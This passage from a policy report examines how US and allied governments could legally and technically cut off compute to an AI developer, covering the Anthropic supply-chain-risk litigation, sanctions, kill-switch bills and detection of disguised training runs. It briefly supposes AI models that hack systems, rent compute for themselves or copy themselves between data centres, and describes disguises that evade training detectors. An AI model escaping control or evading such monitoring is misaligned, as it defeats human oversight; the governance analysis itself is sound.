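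A developer can win this argument and still have no compute. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that the Pentagon had labelled the technology firm Hesai a "Chinese military company" without a proper hearing. The court sent the case back to the Pentagon but left the label in place.

The First Amendment limits the reasons for which the government can seek a cutoff, even when it only makes a request. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the NRA sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. An official who asked cloud providers to drop Tarnbrook for criticising the President would face the same kind of lawsuit, even if every provider was free to refuse.

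### Sanctions on American organisations

Sanctions under IEEPA come closest to passing the test, because a blocking order binds every US person at once. The government has used them against American organisations with foreign ties. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago let the government freeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, because it found that foreigners could have an interest in the money without legally owning it.

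Courts set limits in two later cases. In February 2004 OFAC froze the assets of an Oregon charity, Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, while it investigated links to a Saudi organisation of the same name. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the charity's eventual sanctions listing, but held that OFAC had given the charity too little explanation and should have obtained a warrant before freezing its property. The court also protected a local group's right to advocate jointly with the charity.

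In February 2006, OFAC froze the money of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated whether the charity was funding Hamas. A federal judge held in 2009 that the freeze required a warrant based on probable cause, and that OFAC had denied the charity a fair chance to respond. OFAC never finished adding KindHearts to its sanctions list, and the charity did not reopen.

These rulings came eight and three years after the freezes. A compute cutoff could ruin a developer in a fraction of that time, so a right to sue OFAC might help Tarnbrook little unless a judge suspended the order early.

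The government would still need to show a foreign interest and a threat that came largely from abroad. It could easily show both if a foreign intelligence service secretly financed Tarnbrook. If a foreign pension fund merely owned 2% of Tarnbrook's shares, the words "any interest" might cover the company, but the danger would still come from a model made in Virginia, and OFAC would have little to cite in support of blocking an American firm.

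### Emergency powers over industry and networks

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defence orders ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, whether or not the customer is foreign. It also protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break another contract, which would help a provider if Tarnbrook sued it.

The President could order every large provider to reserve its AI chips for defence work. If the order took enough chips, Tarnbrook and many other customers would have none. An order that denied chips only to Tarnbrook would be closer to a cutoff, but it would use a law meant for getting things made to stop a particular company, and there is no clear precedent for that. Controlling the general civilian market under the act requires extra findings, including that the material is scarce and essential to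 defence.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks more like a power to order a shutdown. In a war or a threat of war, the President can close facilities for "wire communication", remove their equipment or take control of them. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre full of fibre-optic cables is such a facility. In a lesser emergency, the President can close radio stations but not wire facilities.

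Even if a court accepted the argument, section 706 applies to buildings and equipment rather than customers. Closing a data centre to stop Tarnbrook would also cut off every hospital and bank with servers there. The government could instead take control of the data centres and close only Tarnbrook's account. It would have to do this at every provider that might accept Tarnbrook as a customer, and it would have to pay compensation.

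### Court injunctions

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day. Under the federal rules, an injunction binds the defendant and anyone with notice of it who actively helps the defendant break it. If a court ordered Tarnbrook to stop training, a provider that received the order and kept renting it the chips for that training would risk punishment for contempt. The government would have to notify every provider but would not have to sue each one.

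The government would struggle to find a law that Tarnbrook has broken, because no federal law generally forbids training a dangerous model. If the model were already breaking into computers, prosecutors could use computer-crime law. In 2011 the Justice Department used a restraining order and seizure warrants to take over the servers behind Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. A judge would have much less to act on if the model had not hacked anyone but might do so next year.

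Judges have sometimes tried to bind a whole industry. In April 2022 a federal judge in New York ordered every American internet service provider to block three pirate streaming sites, and told hosting firms and other suppliers to stop serving them. But the sites' operators never appeared in court to contest the order, whereas Tarnbrook's lawyers certainly would.

### The Pentagon's order against Anthropic

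In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to stop doing business with any company that did business with Anthropic. None of these laws provides for such a measure.

American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military was using its models.

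Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept, and warned that he might otherwise label it a supply chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the label treated it as a threat. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

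The next afternoon, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The post did not mention compute but, taken literally, it covered selling it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's main suppliers, all hold military cloud contracts, but a provider with no military business could have ignored the post. It was still the closest thing to a domestic cutoff that the US government is known to have tried.

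Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not publicly known to have withdrawn compute from Anthropic, and within about a week all three said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work outside defence. They may have doubted that the post was lawful, and they had billions of dollars of Anthropic's business to lose. The formal papers that followed were also much narrower than the post.

Smaller customers were more nervous. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Several law firms suggested that military contractors reconsider their ties to Anthropic. A cloud provider with less to gain from Anthropic than Amazon had might also have distanced itself.

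### What the two procurement laws allowed

Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws. Both cover what the Pentagon buys, directly or through its contractors.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon technology purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
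| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin struck down the label in August 2026 | The court upheld the label 2–1 in September 2026 |
| Does the label stop a cloud provider renting chips to Anthropic? | No | Apparently not |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 label. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully choosing another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

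Hegseth's ban on commercial activity therefore stood for 27 days. The charities waited much longer for relief, but a developer whose providers had obeyed the ban would still have lost almost a month of training, and possibly its place in the queue for chips.

The government eventually conceded that no statute supported the ban. Its lawyers argued that the judge should read the post more narrowly, since Hegseth had no authority to issue such a broad order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument. Hegseth had never withdrawn the post, and his department could enforce it quietly by denying contracts to firms that disobeyed.

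Lin's final judgment on 27 August also found the label unlawful. The Pentagon had based it entirely on a four-page memo written after the two posts. According to the memo, Anthropic could switch off Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and the government dropped the point. The day after Hegseth signed the label, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing.

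The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the section 4713 label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has a timeline of the case). It upheld the label on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

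The wording of the 2018 law made much of the difference. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, and that Anthropic does so when it trains each new version. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252.

They did disagree with Lin about speech, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on AI regulation. They also accepted a hearing after the decision because they found that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly, while Lin had found no urgency. Her view of the motive seems more convincing for Hegseth's post, which attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. The Pentagon's refusal to buy a product with unwanted restrictions is easier to explain without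 retaliation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will agree, since it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the section 4713 label keeps Claude out of Pentagon work, while Lin's judgment blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

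The label can still drive away customers it does not cover. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers, suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. An official who wanted to pressure Tarnbrook could probably get some of this effect with a label alone, but probably not from the largest cloud providers.

### Bills in Congress

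Two bills would give the government clearer powers over American AI developers. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026, after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

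The bill places the duty on developers, so it does not appear to require cloud providers to refuse anyone. The government would order Tarnbrook to use its own switch. Like the June export order, this would depend on the developer's cooperation. It would also require the switch to work.

The bill could still help with a cutoff indirectly. If Tarnbrook ignored a shutdown order, it would be breaking a federal law, and the government currently has no such violation to cite when it asks for an injunction. A judge could then order the company to stop, and the government could send that order to every provider. Congress could save a step by letting the Secretary address the original order to providers as well.

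Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants the bill passed before the new Congress begins in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

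A ban of this kind could apply to cloud providers even if it did not mention them. Federal law punishes people who knowingly help someone commit a federal crime. If building a banned system were a crime, a provider that knew what Tarnbrook was building would have to stop renting it chips. The government would still need a way to tell every provider about Tarnbrook, because that law would not cover a provider that did not know.

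### British and Canadian powers

Britain and Canada have general emergency laws that could support a domestic cutoff. Their security laws for networks are narrower.

| Power | Whom it can bind | Could it make every provider refuse one customer? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Anyone | Probably, in an emergency that threatens serious damage |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act 2016, national security notices | Telecommunications operators, a term that can include cloud firms | Possibly, with a separate notice to each firm |
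| UK Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 | Public telecommunications providers | No, because it restricts their suppliers rather than their customers |
| Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 | Anyone | Probably, in a declared emergency |
| Canada's Bill C-8, as introduced in 2025 | Telecommunications service providers | It could cut off a customer's network service, but probably not its rented servers |

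British ministers can use the 2004 act to make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No British government has used this part of the act. A national security notice, which a judicial commissioner must approve, would be less public. The firm that receives one normally cannot disclose it, so Tarnbrook might never learn why it had lost its servers.

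Canada has ordered its entire financial industry to refuse certain domestic customers. In February 2022, during trucker protests against Covid-19 rules, the government declared an emergency and told banks, insurers, payment firms and crowdfunding sites to stop dealing with people involved in the blockades. The firms had to check their customer lists, and the order protected them from lawsuits if they complied in good faith. They froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. The government ended the emergency after nine days.

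This was almost exactly a domestic cutoff, with banks in place of cloud providers. The freezes took effect within days, partly because banks already knew who their customers were. But in January 2024 a federal judge ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable and that the freezes had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in January 2026, almost four years after the accounts were unfrozen.

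### Whether to create a standing power

Both supporters and opponents of a permanent power to cut off domestic developers can cite the Anthropic case. Hegseth's post shows how an official may behave when no proper procedure exists. He announced the punishment before his staff wrote the reasons, and the affected companies had to guess what the ban meant. A statute could require evidence before the order, a judge's approval within a day or two, and an expiry date. It could also require providers to keep the developer's files safe while the case continued.

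A standing power would also save time in an emergency. If Tarnbrook lost control of a model that was copying itself between data centres, officials without such a power might spend the first day debating whether a data centre is a "wire communication" facility.

A government could use this power against its critics. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, a column by Charles (2026), warns in its headline that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the bill, which applies only to systems capable of catastrophic harm, but officials would decide which systems met that description. In Anthropic's case, 38 people who work in AI told the court that the Pentagon's actions threatened open debate among the people who best understand the technology.

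Supporters of the Pentagon reply that a company should not control how the military uses what it buys. AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a supplier cannot expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a fair argument for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier, but it does not justify stopping the original one from renting computers to serve its other customers.

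Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. That threat would be far more serious if the government could also cut off a company's compute. Losing military contracts would cost Anthropic billions of dollars by its own estimate, but losing its cloud providers would stop almost everything it does.

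A badly written statute could leave developers worse off than they are now. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was easy to defeat because no law supported it. The government lost under section 3252, which requires an adversary and something like sabotage, but won on nearly the same facts under the 2018 law, which covers any person and doesn't require a bad motive. If Congress lets officials cut off any developer that poses a "national security risk", a developer in Tarnbrook's position may lose its best legal argument. A safer law would name the dangers that justify a cutoff, such as a model that has escaped its developer's control, and would exclude a company's public statements and its refusal to sign a contract.

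## Finding the customer's accounts and closing them

A legal order gives providers a customer's name. They have to find that customer's accounts, close them at about the same time, and tell the government what they found.

### Wording the order

An order that names only Sablemere, the hypothetical foreign lab, could miss its subsidiary's backups and the chatbot it runs through a reseller. Officials can list every affiliate they know of. Such a list is easy for providers to follow, but it goes out of date when Sablemere registers another company. An ownership test like OFAC's 50% rule also covers unlisted companies, but each provider then has to investigate who owns its customers.

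Officials can also look at who benefits from the compute. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access covers compute provided "to or for" companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster. The word "for" would probably cover an unrelated firm that rents chips on Sablemere's behalf. A good order would combine a list of names with an ownership test and a ban on serving anyone who acts for Sablemere.

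Microsoft's sanctions and export violations show that checking only the listed name can miss a restricted customer's affiliates. The Russian firm United Shipbuilding was under restrictions, but Export Compliance Daily (2023) quotes the finding that "an increased number of software licenses were added under non-listed affiliates' enterprise agreements". A cloud provider could check for affiliates whose usage jumps just after the order, since they may be taking over Sablemere's work.

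The order must also specify how much a provider must know before it is at fault. OFAC can penalise a provider that had no idea it was serving a blocked person, while the November rule requires "knowledge". A knowledge standard is fairer to a provider deceived by a customer, but it can reward one that avoids asking questions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that export rules address this by requiring exporters to inquire when they see warning signs and forbidding them to "self-blind".

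### Serving it on providers and resellers

Publishing the order notifies every provider at once, but it also warns the customer, Sablemere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can move in under half an hour. If one provider acts at noon and another at two o'clock, Sablemere has time to copy its weights from the slower provider.

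Officials could instead send a confidential order to the providers they know hold Sablemere's largest accounts, and publish the general order once those providers have closed them. Small providers need someone on call to receive orders outside business hours. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic arrived late on a Friday afternoon, and a neocloud with no weekend legal staff might not read such a letter until Monday.

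Both the reseller and the firm that owns the machines should receive the order, so that the owner can switch off the chips if the reseller is slow or uncooperative.

### What providers can see

Heim and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect a lot of information for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention, but that customers can falsify some kinds more easily than others.

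| Information | Examples | What it helps establish | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type of machine, hours of use | How much compute the customer had | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
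| Readings from single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | The same, in more detail | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, model settings | Which model it is | Providers normally do not collect it |

A cutoff depends most on knowing who the customer is, and identity is the easiest customer information to fake. Billing records are very reliable, but they show only that somebody rented the machines, not who did.

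Billing records do let a provider work out how much training a customer could have done. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time and the share of that speed the customer probably achieved. Suppose Sablemere rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that:

20,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

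This is an upper limit for any single model, because Sablemere may have divided the time among several jobs. For comparison, President Biden's AI order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

Providers also meter traffic in and out of their data centres. They can notice when a customer who normally sends out very little has just sent several terabytes, even if encryption prevents them from reading the files.

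The record is similar on platforms where customers use a finished model without renting servers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that four such platforms can trace requests to an authenticated account, although this does not fully verify who is behind the account.

### Matching the name to accounts

Each provider now searches its customer records for Sablemere and its affiliates. Even a simple search sometimes fails. Amazon paid $134,523 in 2020 to settle apparent sanctions violations that resulted from faulty screening (OFAC, 2020). Its system missed an address in "Yalta, Krimea", and in several hundred cases it missed the correctly spelled names and addresses of people on the sanctions list (findings quoted in WorldECR, 2020).

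Microsoft's failures are closer to the problem of finding an existing cloud customer. According to OFAC (2023), Microsoft did not combine the names, addresses and tax numbers it held in different databases. It missed Cyrillic and Chinese versions of listed names, although many customers had supplied their details in those scripts. It was also slow to recheck existing customers when the list changed. Such a delay would seriously undermine a cutoff, because the target already has an account.

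Some of these mistakes are easy to prevent. The order can list Sablemere's name in its original script, along with its addresses, tax numbers and internet domains. Microsoft now rescreens its data continuously and has investigators who together work in 16 languages. Better software would not have solved everything, because some employees in Microsoft's Russian office appear to have deliberately hidden a customer's identity after the screening correctly rejected the customer.

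A looser search finds more of Sablemere's accounts but also flags more accounts that belong to other customers. Suppose a provider has two million accounts, ten of which belong to Sablemere. Its search finds nine of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, or about 2,000 accounts. Fewer than one in 200 of the flagged accounts would belong to Sablemere.

The provider would make far fewer wrong matches if it started with its biggest customers. If only 200 customers rent more than a thousand AI chips, the same error rate would give about a one-in-five chance of any wrong match among them. Staff could check all 200 by hand in a day.

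### How far to trust identity checks

Matching is easier if the provider verified its customers when they signed up. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require compute providers to do this, as it already does with banks. The checks would apply only to customers whose total computing operations exceeded a threshold, and providers can calculate that total from their billing records. Providers would look for fraud, keep records and report customers who matched high-risk profiles set by the government. The government could also make providers deny access to customers of concern. A new team in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

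Egan and Heim also considered an AI system that tries to rent compute for itself, for example to run more copies. Checking that every large customer is a real legal entity would make this harder.

Few customers rent frontier-scale compute, so Heim and colleagues suggest that providers vet them as banks vet their riskiest clients. A provider could commission an intelligence report on a company's owners, which would be far too expensive to do for somebody renting one server. Avellar and Grunewald rate improved customer checks as only moderately effective, but their review mainly concerns chip exports, where the checks screen a buyer before a sale and don't reveal what happens afterwards. A cloud provider has a continuing relationship with the customer, so it could repeat the checks.

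*Global Shell Games* (2012), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, describes the best experiment on whether firms check their customers' identities. Posing as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to identify their customers. The researchers randomly varied whether the emails seemed to come from an ordinary customer or suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

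Many firms never replied. In 48% of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in rich countries, including the United States and Britain, did worse than firms in tax havens. Signs of terrorist financing made firms less likely to reply or to offer an anonymous company. Firms also replied less often when they saw signs of corruption, but those that did reply were less likely than usual to demand certified documents.

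Telling the firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Both results are a problem for a cutoff that relies on notifying providers, especially since a customer that has just lost its main supplier will pay extra.

The experiment probably exaggerates the risk for the largest cloud purchases. Firms sell company formation cheaply by email, while buying a cluster of 20,000 chips takes long negotiations and a great deal of money. The researchers also stopped before buying anything, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The results are a better guide to small accounts and resellers.

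Even a careful provider can correctly verify that a company exists and still not know who controls it. US company records may not help, since in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a federal requirement to report their owners.

### Customers behind intermediaries

Chinese institutions have already used American clouds through other companies. In August 2024, Reuters reported that more than 50 public tender documents from the previous year showed at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named AWS as the provider. They got access through Chinese intermediaries. One university spent about $28,000 on servers with Nvidia chips that US rules barred from export to China.

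Renting out the chips was generally legal because the export rules covered only shipping them, and AWS said that it complied with the law. The case shows that American chips can serve organisations that have no contract with the American provider. Because the rentals were generally legal, it does not show that providers would fail to identify customers they had been ordered to refuse. Reuters could count only published tenders, so the full scale of the practice is unknown.

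The known purchase was also tiny by the standards of frontier AI. A customer that needed 20,000 chips would have more trouble hiding behind one intermediary. It could use several suppliers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across others. Each provider would then see only a medium-sized account. The government is in the best position to add these accounts together, since providers that compare customer lists may face antitrust problems.

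### Recognising training from outside

If names are unreliable, providers can look at what the machines are doing. Heim and colleagues proposed classifying each large job as training, running a finished model or something else, without opening the customer's files. Research they cited had classified jobs with about 95% accuracy, but mostly standardised jobs that nobody was trying to disguise. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

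Rahman and Tajdari got better results in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), using nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, including 421 in which they tried to hide the training. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. At that rate, a provider checking 1,000 customers who were not training anything would flag about 30 of them.

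The detector's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who had studied it. Accuracy was 99.6% or better when the disguised training ran across several chips, but the largest machines tested had eight chips, while frontier clusters have thousands.

The method needs readings that the customer cannot alter. A cloud provider is well placed to collect them because it normally controls the underlying machine, though it may have less control when it rents out whole machines and lets the customer manage all the software.

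Measuring electricity from outside the chip avoids that problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) used the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 to identify the type of work it was doing with 97% accuracy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated one meter for a whole data centre and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

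The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but observing for a full day still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. Nobody has yet tried this kind of metering on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms. Such a meter would be most useful if officials distrusted the provider itself.

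These methods can help a provider decide which customers to investigate, but none of them can show whose model a customer is training. If an unfamiliar company starts a very large training run two days after Sablemere loses its accounts, the provider should find out who owns that company.

### Stopping the work and keeping the files

Once a provider has found an account, it should close it in an order that gives the customer little chance to react:

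1. Block large transfers out of the account.
2. Cancel the passwords and software keys that control it.
3. Stop the machines.
4. Preserve the stored files and a record of recent activity.

A provider that stops the machines first may find that Sablemere's software automatically starts replacements. New charges after the deadline would reveal the mistake.

Training is fairly easy to interrupt. Kimpson and colleagues note that every step of a large training run waits for the slowest chip, so disconnecting part of the cluster will usually stall the whole job. A chatbot, however, can run as many separate copies, and the provider has to shut down each one.

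Officials have to decide whether the training run may save its progress before it stops. Saving takes little time and makes a wrongful cutoff much easier to repair, but it also leaves a more advanced model on the disk. If the model is attacking other systems, the provider should stop it immediately and accept the loss of unsaved progress.

The files need as much care. Providers routinely wipe a machine's own disks before renting it to someone else, so weights stored there could be lost unless the provider copies them first. A customer's automatic deletion settings can also keep deleting files after the customer has lost access. If Sablemere holds the encryption keys, the provider can block Sablemere's access to the files but cannot read them, and an investigator would also need the keys to read them.

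The order should specify who pays for storage, because otherwise the provider has a reason to delete the data as soon as it can. Storage costs about two cents per gigabyte a month, so two terabytes of weights cost only $40 a month, but ten petabytes of training data cost $200,000. The order should also specify what happens to files that belong to Sablemere's own customers.

### Reporting back

OFAC gives companies ten business days to report frozen property, which would be much too slow for a compute cutoff. A cutoff order could require a first report within hours, listing the accounts, when each one closed, how much compute each had used in recent months and any large transfers before the closure. Providers that found no accounts should also have to report, because otherwise officials could not tell whether they had searched or had missed the order.

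Officials can look for missing accounts by comparing the providers' reports with the customer's financial records. If Sablemere's records show that it spent $300 million on compute last year, and the providers' reports add up to only $240 million, some of the other $60 million may have paid for accounts that nobody has found.

Officials would also need to check the reports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares customer checks to employers withholding tax from wages, and argues that later audits are still necessary. Avellar and Grunewald describe audits of how much compute each provider supplies to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective, but the idea is new and providers would have to share sensitive data. BIS has too few staff to do much of this work, and no system yet exists for accrediting private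 auditors to help with export controls.

### Correcting mistaken matches

A mistaken match can do harm long before anyone corrects it. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because the credit bureau TransUnion had flagged him as a possible match for OFAC's list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. His lawsuit, which reached the Supreme Court in 2021, covered 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

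OFAC advises firms to compare a customer's details with everything in a listing, such as addresses, birth dates and identity numbers, and to contact OFAC if they are still unsure. A cloud cutoff would need the same kind of help line, open all night. Providers should suspend accounts before terminating them, so that a customer who proves its identity can get everything back.

A customer cut off by mistake would probably bear the loss. Firms that follow a sanctions order in good faith are immune from liability, and that immunity may well cover an honest mistake about who the customer is. A hospital that loses its servers for a day might then have nobody to sue. The government could offer compensation, which would also give officials a reason to word their orders carefully.

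### Wrongful cutoffs, privacy and missed accounts

How many mistakes to accept depends on what the government is trying to prevent. If it wants to stop a training run, it can tolerate missing small accounts, because a few dozen chips are of little use for frontier training. Providers can concentrate on their largest customers, where wrong matches are rare and a detailed investigation is practical.

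This approach also limits intrusion on privacy. Large AI customers are mostly companies, which data protection law generally protects less than individuals. Power readings and billing records reveal much less than code or data, though Heim and colleagues warn that detailed readings from single machines could expose something about a customer's data. Foreign customers may still worry that the government will use the same records for surveillance. According to Heim and colleagues, the government used foreign intelligence law in 2022 to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

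Keeping model weights out of reach is much harder, because a small storage account can hold the whole model. Providers would have to search millions of ordinary accounts, and wrong matches would soon outnumber right ones. Closing every flagged account would hurt thousands of unrelated customers, but checking each one first would give Sablemere time to move its files. For doubtful small accounts, a provider could block only unusually large outgoing transfers for a day or two while it checked who the customer was. Most customers would not notice, but a few would be unable to retrieve a backup when they needed it.

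## Extending the order to data centres abroad

If every American data centre refused Sablemere, the invented foreign laboratory, it could still look for chips in Malaysia or Brazil. US officials cannot directly switch off servers there, but they can put pressure on the operator if it is an American firm, if its chips depend on American technology, or if it will want more of those chips later. In November 2026 BIS, the US export control office, issued a rule that relies mainly on the origin of the chips and on threats to future supply.

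### American firms abroad

If OFAC listed Sablemere, an American company would have to close Sablemere's account in Frankfurt as quickly as one in Virginia. But a provider may run its overseas data centres through a subsidiary incorporated in the host country. Most US sanctions programmes do not treat such a subsidiary as a US person, though the programmes for Cuba and Iran bind foreign subsidiaries. The parent's American staff would still have to stop helping the subsidiary serve Sablemere. An order could avoid disputes over whether it covers foreign subsidiaries by naming them expressly.

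Other countries may not accept a US cutoff order that covers data centres on their territory. In 1982 President Reagan forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. A court in The Hague nevertheless ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver goods it had sold for the project. The court did not accept that American ownership gave the US government authority over a Dutch firm. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

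OFAC has less power over a provider with no American parent. It can penalise such a provider for causing an American to break the rules, for example by sending Sablemere's payments through a New York bank. In 2017 CSE TransTel, a Singapore company, and its parent agreed to pay about $12 million over dollar payments connected with Iran. A provider that took Sablemere's money in another currency would avoid that risk, but OFAC could still threaten to add it to the sanctions list for supporting a blocked person.

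### Jurisdiction through the chip

US export controls apply to a chip regardless of who owns it. A chip shipped from the United States remains subject to them after a Malaysian company buys it and after that company resells it.

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, but they use American software and equipment. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if they were made with specified American technology or software, or if the factory's main equipment was made with such technology. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule keeps the version for advanced computing chips, which applies to every destination.

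A foreign-made product is normally exempt from US export controls if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. BIS removed that exemption for chips going to the data centres the new rule covers, so an American chip bound for one of them remains controlled even when it is built into a foreign-made server.

This kind of authority has worked on foreign companies before. In 2020 BIS extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made with American tools for Huawei, the Chinese technology company. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying Huawei that September. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei disk drives that BIS said were subject to the same rule. But these cases concerned the supply of new goods, and a data centre that already has its chips can keep running them even if nobody will sell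 it more.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued it under the Export Control Reform Act without first asking for comments, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "Super intelligence" is the term that has replaced "artificial intelligence" in US official documents. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Because BIS did not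 write the rule, it may have more difficulty explaining unclear passages to the operators who have to follow them.

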